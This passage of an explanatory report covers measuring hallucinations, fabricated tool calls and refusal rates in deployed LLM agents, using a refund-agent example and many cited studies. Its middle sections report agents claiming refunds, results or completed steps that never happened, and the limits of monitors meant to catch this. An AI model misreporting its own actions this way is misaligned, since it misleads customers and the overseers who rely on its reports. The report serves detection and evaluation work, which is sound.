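The team then tested how much this choice affects automatic labels. Three small models each answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers by whether they contained anything false, consulting outside sources where necessary. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

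Seven LLM judges labelled the same answers under different instructions. In one version, they had to flag anything the reference answer did not support, and in another, only contradictions and false details. The table shows the totals for four of the judges and an entailment model. Humans labelled 499 answers as sound and 401 as hallucinations.

| Detector | "Unsupported": false alarms | "Unsupported": missed | "False": false alarms | "False": missed |
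|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | – | – |

Changing the instruction cut GPT-5.4's false alarms to a fifth. Many of the false alarms came from correct answers with extra detail. In a separate test, removing the extra detail reduced the share of correct answers flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. A more capable judge did not reliably avoid the problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are both frontier models, but they interpreted the first instruction very differently. With the second instruction, the small Llama model raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of the hallucinations.

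These false alarms are errors only if the aim is to find false statements. Valjakka and colleagues accept that the right aim for RAG is often to check whether the sources support an answer. Their reference answers were very short, and a full refund policy would support far more of what an agent writes. An operator should therefore expect fewer false alarms from an entailment model than the table shows.

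### How well judges agree with people on retrieved documents

Judges agree most closely with human annotators when they are given the right answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a prepared summary of the expected one. It agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 examples, while the annotators agreed with each other on 97%. Operators rarely have such summaries for live questions. The judge also returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, which the team counted as "false". Handling these missing verdicts differently could change a reported rate by up to five points even if the answers stayed the same.

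*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot closer to the customer-service agent, which answers students' questions from policy documents. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 2 after seeing the passages the chatbot had retrieved, and people graded them on the same scale.

| Quality graded | Average from people | Average from GPT-5.4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 |
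| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 |

The average groundedness scores are nearly identical, but a kappa of 0.40 shows only moderate agreement on individual answers, so the judge's errors evidently cancelled out. An operator could perhaps use such a judge to track an average, but it would often misidentify which answers to block or review. For correctness, the judge's scores were too high as well as inconsistent.

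In *The RAT* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge was also too lenient. It recognised most successful searches and answers but passed many failures, so it overestimated the success rate. Judges can therefore err in either direction, depending on the model and its instructions, and an operator has to measure the errors on its own traffic before correcting a rate for them. In *The RAT*, a large number of noisy automatic verdicts could not replace even a modest number of human labels.

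Agreement among several language-model judges is limited evidence that their gradings are correct, because the models can share a mistake. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial products, three such judges were unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. In the same comparison, about 2% of answers from each RAG system were wrong even though the system had returned sources, mostly because the retrieved text did not settle the question and the model answered anyway. Counting replies that carry a citation would miss these errors.

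Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed they were right 89% of the time. The researchers suspect that the long source documents made the work hard. If a judge disagrees with one reviewer on a long document, the reviewer may well be wrong.

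Reviewers also need a rule for borderline cases. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), one person reviewed apparent false alarms, where judges had flagged answers that refused or described a conflict in the sources. Under a strict definition of grounding, some of these flags pointed to a different error in the answer. Under a definition that covered only whether the answer had adopted a planted error, the same flags were artefacts of the test. Because only one person did this review, it can't show how common such cases are.

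### Errors in ChatGPT's ordinary traffic

A company with access to real conversations can also check claims against the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model in August 2025, describes such a test on prompts representative of ChatGPT's production traffic. The models could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reported these results:

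| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For GPT-5-thinking, the 4.5% in the first column is the share of claims with any error, including minor ones, while the 4.8% in the second is the share of responses with a major error. If errors of all kinds occurred independently across its claims, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one.

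The last column is necessary because a model can make fewer errors by saying less. If the customer-service agent stopped mentioning refund periods, it would make no errors about them, but customers would have to ask elsewhere. Saying less does not explain most of GPT-5-thinking's improvement. Assuming that every claim was either correct or incorrect, it made about 0.34 incorrect claims per response, compared with o3's 1.12, a drop of roughly 70%, while correct claims fell by only 6%. GPT-5-main gave 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so part of its lower error rate may come from leaving out riskier details.

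To check the grader, people independently judged the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. That is plausible, because trained annotators often make mistakes, but OpenAI was judging its own grader and does not report in the card how many disagreements were missed errors and how many were false alarms. The check also covered only extracted claims, so it could not find claims the grader had missed. Because people and the grader disagreed on a quarter of the claims, the 4.5% is much less certain than its decimal place suggests. The large gap between GPT-5-thinking and o3 is stronger evidence, provided the grader treated both models' answers alike.

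For public test questions that call for long factual answers, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each response. A separate instance of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each as true, false or unsure. GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. When grading its own answers, o3 could miss mistakes that it repeats, but that bias would have favoured o3, which still did worse.

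Harder questions produce far higher hallucination rates. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models on difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Without web search, GPT-5-thinking's average hallucination rate was 64.8%. Search reduced the average rate for two later models, from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. An operator therefore can't assume that an answer is correct because the model searched first.

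The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, which leaves about 5% unanswered. For its own test, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, divides wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. By that formula, GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate on SimpleQA would be 89% instead of 40%. The formula measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't give a correct answer. In a later version of the company's ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Any model could achieve that by declining almost every question, so this rate too should be reported with the share of correct answers.

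### What Astra's 4.2% leaves unexplained

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing in the announcement shows that this benchmark is comparable to the test on which GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 4.5%. The announcement lists the benchmark under alignment and also describes a test of whether models misrepresent their own capabilities, on which Astra did about three times better than Sol. OpenAI does not say whether these are the same test. If they are, the 4.2% is weak evidence of how often Astra gets facts about the world wrong.

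The reported rates also changed during the launch. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate was 4.2% at first, then 2%, then 4.2% again, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test set-up, and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimate. Astra's rate stayed well below Sol's throughout, but a variation of two points is large when the rate is 4.2%.

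Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not state the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate the sampling error. For a rate of 4.2%, a simple 95% interval would run from about 1.4% to 7.0% with 200 independent items, and from about 3.8% to 4.6% with 10,000. A fall to 2% could be chance with 200 items but almost certainly not with 10,000.

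### What users' complaints can show

Customers sometimes know facts that no checker can access, such as the date the money arrived. They report errors directly by pressing a thumbs-down button or correcting the agent, and indirectly by asking again or demanding to speak to a person. Companies already use such behaviour as a signal. For example, OpenAI trained the component that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower models partly on when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

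| Signal | Why it is useful | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | It refers to a particular answer | The customer dislikes a correct answer, such as a justified refusal to refund |
| Correction | It contains a rival claim that the company can check | The customer is mistaken |
| Repeated question | The customer doesn't have to file a report | The answer was correct but hard to understand |
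| Escalation to a person | Staff may establish what was true | The case is complicated, or the customer prefers people |

A correction is probably the most informative of the four. If a user writes "Your website says fifteen days", the operator knows which claim to check and where to look. A thumbs-down on the same reply could be about the refund period, the tone or the cracked kettle. Approval ratings can also reward pleasing answers over accurate ones.

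Many errors never reach any of these counters. A customer can't notice a wrong refund period until the fifth day has passed, and by then the conversation is closed. Customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain, and they may give up if the agent wrongly says a guarantee has expired. Errors that confirm what the user already believed are especially hard to notice, and RAG systems seem prone to them. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, questions containing a false assumption often had some of the highest hallucination rates, because many systems accepted the assumption instead of rejecting it.

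The number of complaints therefore depends on much more than the number of errors. Let $N$ be the number of answers, $r$ the share that are wrong, $q$ the chance that a customer notices an error, $s$ the chance that a customer who notices reports it, and $d$ the chance of a complaint about a sound answer. The expected number of complaints is

$$F = N\,[\,r\,q\,s + (1-r)\,d\,].$$

Suppose 5% of the agent's 100,000 daily answers are wrong, customers notice a fifth of the errors and report 5% of those, and 0.2% of correct answers also draw a complaint. The operator receives 50 complaints about real errors and 190 about correct answers. Errors make up 21% of flagged answers, about four times their share of all answers. If the error rate doubled to 10%, complaints would rise only from 240 to 280. A more prominent thumbs-down button could double complaints even if the answers stayed the same. The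 operator knows $F$ and $N$ but not the other four quantities, so it can't calculate $r$ from the number of complaints.

Complaints are more useful as a source of difficult test cases. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took anonymised ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger improvement with the same method. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at its fastest settings with little reasoning, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

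OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production and should not be used to estimate production rates. Comparisons between models can also be skewed, because the conversations were chosen for an earlier model's failures. If some of those failures were Sol's own, the set is harder for Sol than for a model whose mistakes played no part in the selection. A new model that made just as many errors, but different ones, would also repeat fewer of the flagged errors.

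To forecast rates for all traffic, OpenAI used a different sample, drawn uniformly from past text conversations of users who allow the company to use their data. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the last reply in each conversation, and automated judges labelled the new replies. Random selection removes the bias towards conversations in which somebody complained, but the sample still leaves out users who don't share their data. The judges also make errors, and OpenAI acknowledges that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision.

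The company with the refund agent could likewise have staff check 200 random replies a day to estimate its error rate, and read complaints separately to find rare faults. An error that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear in the sample only about once every 50 days, but a customer who encounters it might complain the same day.

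## What shows that an agent has invented a step, a tool result or a success?

An agent can hallucinate about its own work, such as by telling a customer that it has sent a refund when it never called the refund tool. Such inventions are often easier to prove than errors of fact, because the software that runs the tools can record every call and result independently of what the model writes. The operator can check the log to see whether a refund was sent without having to decide whether the customer deserved one.

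Suppose the refund agent has three tools: `find_order`, `refund_status` and `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. Each row below shows a separate run for the customer with the cracked kettle.

| What the agent invents | Trace | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | `instant_refund(order="K-2071")` → error: unknown tool | Nothing yet |
| An argument | `issue_refund(order="K-2071", amount=40, skip_approval=true)` → error: unknown argument | Nothing yet |
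| A tool result | `refund_status(order="K-2071")` → empty result | "Your bank received the money on Tuesday" |
| An action | `find_order(order="K-2071")` → price: £40.00 | "I've refunded £40 to your card" |

An invented tool or argument does little harm by itself, since the call fails and the agent can try again. An invented result or action is worse because the customer believes it. If the agent issues a forbidden refund and reports it truthfully, it has broken a rule but hasn't hallucinated.

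*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a simulated industrial site. A user asked whether the water flow in a cooling machine was abnormal during a certain week. One agent ran the detection tool, which returned nothing. Another agent then wrote a summary reporting anomalies. Anyone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

Test runs suggest that such inventions are common. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) published the industrial maintenance tasks that produced the traces in that audit. Its automatic search for new kinds of failure in about 881 of its own traces found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, about 8% of all actions. Four in five of those runs had failed, so the rate may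 be lower in ordinary use. The count also leaves out invented calls that ran without an error, because it covers only calls that failed when executed or that the harness (the software connecting the model to its tools) rejected.

### Checks that need no model

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing traces against rules, records each step of a run as

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

where $n_i$ is the name of the tool, $a_i$ its arguments, $r_i$ the result and $i$ the position in the run. Ordinary code can then carry out four checks:

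1. Does the tool exist? The name $n_i$ must be on the operator's list of registered tools. `instant_refund` is not.
2. Do the arguments fit the schema, the tool's declared list of arguments and the values each can take? `issue_refund` has no argument called `skip_approval`.
3. Does every name, number and date in the answer appear in a tool result? *AgentLTL* has a rule of this kind, which in symbols is $E(y) \subseteq \bigcup_i E(r_i)$, where $E$ extracts these items from the answer $y$ or from a result. "Tuesday" appears in no result, so the answer fails.
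4. Does every claimed action have a matching call that succeeded? "I've refunded £40" needs a successful call to `issue_refund` with an amount of 40.

An operator can't rely on the agent's permission system to check whether a tool exists. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a permission system decides which of the real tools an agent may use, so it never evaluates a name that nobody registered.

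Checks on tool names and arguments are almost free of error because they compare structured data. Checks on the answer are harder because they must first find the claims in ordinary text. They have to treat "£40" and "40.00" as the same amount. A correct answer can also contain numbers that appear in no tool result, such as the £80 total for two returned kettles or an order number from the customer's message. A number check can also pass a false answer. If the tool results give five days for delivery and fifteen for refunds, "your refund will arrive within five days" passes because the number five appears in the results.

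It is safer to compare each claim with the particular field it describes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that does this. Whenever a tool runs, the harness writes a receipt containing the tool's name, the number of results and key facts such as prices and dates, and signs it with a key that the model never sees. The model must label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it and state whether the claim is a direct result or an inference. A checker then compares each claim with its receipt.

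Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The table compares the receipts with a simpler check that looks for suspicious patterns in the text.

| Planted error | Caught with receipts | Caught with text patterns |
|---|---|---|
| A call that never ran | 94.2% | 20% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool found something | 91.3% | 25% |
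| A wrong value | 89.1% | 30% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 45% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% | 15% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 12% |

The receipts raised false alarms on 4% of the sound scenarios. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average only 87%, and the two figures should match because the six kinds were equally common. The test was also fairly easy, because each invented call cited a call number that didn't exist, whereas a real agent might write "I've refunded you" and cite nothing. Models followed the labelling instructions in only 85% to 92% of answers. The signature stops a model from forging a receipt, but an operator could make the same comparisons with an ordinary log that the model can't edit.

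### Answers with no tool call behind them

The most obvious sign of invention is an answer that reports a result when the agent has called no tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports how often this happened in 13 models that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. It counted a trace as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer still reported a tool's result or an action. The share of fabricated traces ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. The true shares are probably higher, since the rule found only about two-thirds of the cases that a GPT-4.1-mini judge labelled fabricated.

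The harness caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 traces in which a proprietary model called no tool, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and never ran the request. In the refund agent, the same design would send the customer "I've refunded £40" and discard the refund. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces with this harness and 93.5% with a different interface. A sudden rise in fabricated refunds could therefore come from a software update, even if the model hasn't changed. The operator could prevent many of them by rejecting any final answer that follows a request the harness hasn't run.

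Checking only the answer can easily miss fabrications of this kind. On the same 306 traces, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a rule based on word matches with a reference text, but 5.6% when Gurram checked the calls, their arguments and the values the tools should have returned. Three people who labelled 100 traces made similar mistakes when given a description of each task but not the correct tool results. Their majority verdict differed from the trace check in 18 cases, and in eight of these the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

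An agent can answer some questions without calling a tool and without inventing anything. The refund agent can explain how to descale a kettle from general knowledge, but it needs a tool to check whether a parcel has left the warehouse. The operator has to specify which questions require a call. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), when a task's required tool is missing, the LLM judge counts even a direct answer as a hallucination, because the answer should have come from the tool.

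Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, call it "tool bypass" when a model simulates a tool's output instead of calling the tool. They detected this and other tool errors from the model's internal states with up to 86.4% accuracy. Because a missing call is already very easy to find in a log, their method is probably more useful for catching an unsuitable tool or a wrong argument before the call runs. They report that it does particularly well on these errors.

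### Inventions that leave no mark

Suppose `refund_status` returns "requested, 2 October, £40.00" and the agent writes "Your £40 refund went out on 2 October". The answer is false, because the customer has requested the refund but the company hasn't paid it. It still passes all four checks, because the tool exists, the arguments fit, and the date and amount both appear in the result.

| Invention | Mark in the trace |
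|---|---|
| Unregistered tool or undeclared argument | An error from the harness |
| Result from a call that failed or returned nothing | A value that appears in no tool result |
| Action that never happened | No matching successful call |
| Valid argument with the wrong value, such as another customer's order number | None, unless a check compares the call with the request |
| Plausible misreading of a real result | None that a simple check can find |
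| Wrong conclusion from correct results | None that a simple check can find |

A wrong value in a tool call is especially dangerous because everything after it can look normal. Gurram tested this by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, and comparing the outcome with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run produced no tool errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result was for the wrong city and call the tool again. A schema check can't catch the mistake because Manchester is a valid city, so the operator would have to compare the arguments with the customer's request.

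Detecting a misreading requires a tool that can interpret text, such as an LLM judge. Badave and colleagues compared one with human reviewers on their industrial traces. The judge found 78 of the 95 cases in which an agent had skipped a required step or falsely claimed to have completed one, but only 4 of 21 faulty conclusions and 3 of 17 references to things that didn't exist earlier in the trace. Plain code can often catch such references by searching the trace for the missing name or result, so simple checks can be useful even to an operator who already has a judge. The judge also flagged 36 of the 71 traces that people considered sound.

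### Why some flags predicted hallucination and a live monitor failed

Badave and colleagues found a much stronger signal in five yes-or-no flags that described the quality of each run. They compared the flags with the human labels on 213 traces.

| Flag | Traces with hallucinations if the flag was "yes" | If it was "no" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning clear and justified | 9.1% | 94.3% | 0.908 |
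| Result verified | 6.4% | 91.0% | 0.863 |
| Task completed | 2.3% | 90.0% | 0.853 |
| Correct data retrieved | 43.0% | 89.6% | 0.771 |
| Agents called in the right order | 43.7% | 86.6% | 0.738 |

The best classifier the team trained on the traces scored only 0.689. They conclude that light monitors based on such flags are the most practical way to detect hallucinations in real time. They also suggest stopping an agent when its reasoning is unclear and its result is unverified; 97.1% of traces with both problems contained a hallucination.

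Gurram tested a different lightweight monitor and found little benefit. It made the agent abstain after a second tool or schema error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. It also logged expressions of uncertainty but did not act on them. On three open-weight models, the answers it stopped were no more likely to be wrong than answers chosen at random: 30% to 45% of them were wrong, compared with 43% to 55% of all answers.

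Much of the difference comes from the information the flags were based on. The AssetOpsBench framework produced them after each run had ended. According to Patel and colleagues, its LLM judge receives the question, the agent's reasoning, the final response and a description of the expected answer. The refund agent's operator has no expected answer for a new request, and a flag that arrives after the refund can't stop it. The audit's abstract describes the flags as available while the agent is working, which doesn't fit this procedure. It is also unclear who or what assigned the strongest flag, because the judge's published instructions cover task completion, data retrieval and verification of the result, but not clarity and justification.

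The flags also measure some of the same things as the labels they predict. If an agent claimed to have finished a task without carrying out the necessary steps, reviewers counted this as a hallucination, and the LLM judge would mark the same run as incomplete. Skipped or falsely completed steps were the most common kind of hallucination, at 38.5% of those recorded. The human labels may not be fully independent either. The paper describes the reviewers as blind to the judge's verdict on hallucination, but also states that their file contained it and that they were told to ignore it at first.

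Badave and colleagues chose the best flag and measured its performance on the same 213 traces, and they acknowledge that their stopping rule still needs a test on new work. Hallucinations also appeared in 68% of their traces. If only 5% of the refund agent's runs contained a hallucination, a flag with 90.8% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity would be correct for about a third of the runs it flagged.

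Gurram's monitor worked without expected answers and had to act during new runs. It ran on 300 tasks for each open-weight model and 600 for each of two other models, with a control run to show how the agent answered without it. Running the monitor live was a harder test than sorting finished traces, though the paper doesn't show that these kinds of task were new to the monitor's designer.

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor reduced wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks, but the agent also stopped answering a third of the tasks. Abstaining on the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to stop. Most of that gain came from the rule about repeated errors. The number rule did harm. Only 24% of the answers it stopped were wrong, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for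 unsupported figures.

The result for the open-weight models is weaker evidence than it appears, because their labels came from the word-matching rule, which agreed with human reviewers no better than chance on another sample. Labels that poor could make a good monitor look random. But the monitor still did badly when Gurram rescored the GPT-4o-mini runs with the full trace check. Of the 186 answers it stopped, 100 were wrong, while random abstention would have stopped about 130 wrong ones. Differences between the two runs may explain some of that shortfall, since even identical runs disagreed on about 15% of labels.

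The monitor could not have caught the worst inventions. When the experimenter planted a wrong but valid argument, the error rule fired on 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the same tasks ran without it. If an agent had called no tool, the monitor had no result to compare with the answer. An operator could catch these cases with a simple check for a matching tool call, which the monitor lacked.

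### An observer with rules fixed in advance

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tested a detector in live use and committed to the method of analysis before seeing the results. The detector watched the same production system as *When Errors Become Narratives*. It read the finished digests and analyses once a day, as a user would, looking for internal errors that the system had turned into plausible text. Five fixed rules searched for:

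- error codes or diagnostic messages in text meant for the user
- blogs or social media posts cited with phrases such as "research shows"
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that ideas from different fields are essentially the same, without a label showing the strength of the evidence
- repeated filler, headings with no text under them, or empty fields

If a rule fired, an LLM judge examined the text for unsupported claims, answers to questions nobody had asked, system errors treated as news, and empty content presented as a success. The judge had to quote its evidence word for word, and the software discarded any quotation it couldn't find in the text. This prevented the judge from inventing evidence but not from misinterpreting a real sentence. The judge normally ran only after a rule fired, so it also couldn't catch a fabrication that all five rules missed.

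Before the live test, the rules caught all six known fabrications in a test set and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. The rules were based on past incidents, so this mainly showed that they could catch the same failures again. They caught none of four new fabrications, such as a false report that a conference had accepted a paper. Of the 24 past incidents that Wu had labelled, 16 had left no text for the detector to read.

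Wu decided in advance when to switch the detector on and how to judge it, but did not predict how many alerts there would be. The detector could begin to affect quality scores and alert a person once it had no unresolved pattern of false alarms, had either made a confirmed catch or stayed quiet, and cost almost nothing on quiet days. Wu would then measure its precision, how quickly it found failures, and whether a person found any of them first. If there were no alerts, Wu had to report that in the paper as an absence of evidence.

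| Period in 2026 | Days with results | Alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run before the test | – | One recurring false alarm, about star ratings | 0 |
| Recording only, 30 June to 25 July | 26 | 0 | – |
| Switched on, to 7 August | 12 | 0 | – |

With no alerts, precision is zero divided by zero, so Wu correctly reports it as undefined. The detector raised no false alarms, but it also didn't show that it could catch anything in live use. There may have been no failures to find, or the rules may not have covered the kinds that occurred.

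A third possibility is that a detector has stopped working. Wu lists ten silent failures of the detector. Its own tests had been adding false records to its evidence file for about two months. The program that started it never loaded the setting meant to switch it on, which Wu discovered just before the live test. On the first day after the switch, the reports wrongly showed that alerts affected the quality scores. Wu had also disabled each rule in turn to confirm that the fabrication it was meant to catch would then get through. An operator who sees no alerts from the refund agent could plant a false "I've refunded you" in a test copy and see whether an alert arrives.

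After the test, the detector raised no alerts in 56 further daily records up to 5 October. But on 18 August, the system's operator noticed that a nightly report contained an invented credibility label and rated a social media source too highly. None of the five rules could detect either mistake, and the operator added a sixth the same day. At least one day without an alert had therefore included a real failure.

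## How are refused and allowed requests counted, and what do the rates mean?

Operators also count how many requests the system refused, blocked or allowed in each category. To calculate a refusal rate, they have to recognise refusals that the model writes as ordinary prose and choose which total to divide by. Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the refusals were right.

### One record for each request

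Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for her neighbour's order history. The input filter lets the message through, the model declines, and the output filter approves the reply. If each layer adds its decision to a shared counter, this one request produces two allows and one refusal. It is safer to write one record per request:

| Field | Example | Why the count needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and conversation | R-58213, C-9920 | To count each request once and recognise repeated attempts |
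| Category | Another customer's data | To compute a rate for each kind of request |
| Deciding layer | Model | To separate refusals from blocks |
| Outcome | Refused | To separate refusals from abstentions and partial answers |
| Policy version | 14 | To tell which rules applied |
| Model version | The exact release | To tell which model made the decision |

The operator can then get any policy count with a simple query, such as one that counts records with the category "another customer's data" and the outcome "refused". The system has to assign a category to allowed requests too. If a filter records a category only when it blocks a request, the operator can count the blocked requests for another customer's data but not the total number of such requests.

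Uber keeps a similar record for a filter that checks its customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) lists the record's fields as the decision, the agent, the point of the check (input or output), the policy version, the response time and the final outcome. Another operator would need to add the category and model version. Uber's routine metrics contain identifiers and totals but no customer messages. The company keeps message text only for a sample, with access controls and a retention limit.

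### How software recognises a refusal

A separate filter outputs its decision directly, so software can record it. Uber's filter, for example, produces a single token meaning allow or block. Some model providers also return a code when a filter has stopped a response or the model has refused. These codes are easy to count, but they cover only the cases the provider designed them for. If the model writes "I can't share another customer's orders" as a normal reply, the code may be the same as for any finished answer.

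The operator then has to recognise the refusal from its wording. The simplest method is to search for set phrases. *SLDR* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases: "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" or "it's important to". This rule would wrongly count "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. I've refunded £40" as a refusal. It would also miss "We only discuss orders with the account holder" and a refusal written in French.

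Searching for set phrases can therefore overcount or undercount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) compared a longer list of phrases with the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 200 responses about computer security. The list included warnings such as "potentially dangerous", which can also appear in helpful answers. It classed 50% of the responses as refusals, while the reviewers' majority verdict classed 35% as refusals. The two methods agreed on 80% of the responses, so the list wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed five refusals.

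Instead of searching for set phrases, researchers can identify refusals with a language model trained on responses that people have labelled. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, used one to identify refusals of requests for toxin designs. They estimate that its mistakes could change their measure of dangerous output by at most 1.5 percentage points.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared both methods on the same 450 responses to XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. Checking for set phrases gave the same result as human review for 90.0% of the responses, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, did so for 96.3%. Even WildGuard might not be accurate enough to count the refund agent's refusals. If 2% of the agent's 100,000 daily requests end in a refusal, there would be 2,000 refusals a day, but a 3.7% error rate would misclassify 3,700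 replies. The real error rate would probably be lower, since most replies about kettles are much easier to classify than responses to XSTest.

Some teams combine the two methods to save money. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, first searches each response for 48 refusal phrases and sends it to an LLM judge only if it contains one and is longer than 200 characters. The judge can catch replies that open with a refusal but then give the requested information. The first step also classes any response shorter than 30 characters as a refusal, so "Yes, within fifteen days." would count as one.

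*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) built a list of refusal phrases from the responses each model repeated most often, after a person confirmed which of them were refusals. Phrases from this list identified about 72% of all responses as full refusals. A language model sorted the rest into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. An operator could build a similar list from its own agent's replies, but would have to update it whenever a new model phrased its refusals differently.

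### Answers that are neither refused nor allowed

Some responses are hard to classify because people disagree about whether they are refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal*, the disputed cases included replies that asked for clarification, mentioned a limitation before giving some help, or corrected a mistaken assumption in the question. The operator needs to decide how to count such replies before a better classifier can help.

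*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) handles the problem with written rules. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled more than 9,000 responses as complying, refusing or ambiguous. A reply that only asks for clarification counts as ambiguous. An answer that discusses a harmful request but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal, but another team could reasonably call it a safe completion and report a lower refusal rate for the same responses.

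The refund agent could respond to a question about disabling a kettle's safety cut-out in several ways:

| What happens | Outcome to record |
|---|---|
| The agent explains why the cut-out trips and where to get a repair | Safe completion |
| The agent declines, then gives the instructions anyway | Allowed, and a false allow |
| The agent asks which kettle the customer has | Clarification |
| The agent finds nothing about the cut-out in the documents and admits it | Abstention |
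| A filter passes the request to a more restricted model, which answers safely | Safe completion after a hand-over |
| The agent passes the customer to a member of staff | Hand-over to a person |

Safe completions can lower a refusal rate even if the rules stay the same. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* describes how OpenAI has trained models to give these responses, which offer as much help as the safety rules permit, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. Suppose the refund agent refuses 600 of 1,000 questions about disabling safety parts. After an update, it refuses 200 and gives safe completions to the other 400. Its refusal rate drops from 60% to 20%, although it still withholds the instructions in all 600 cases.

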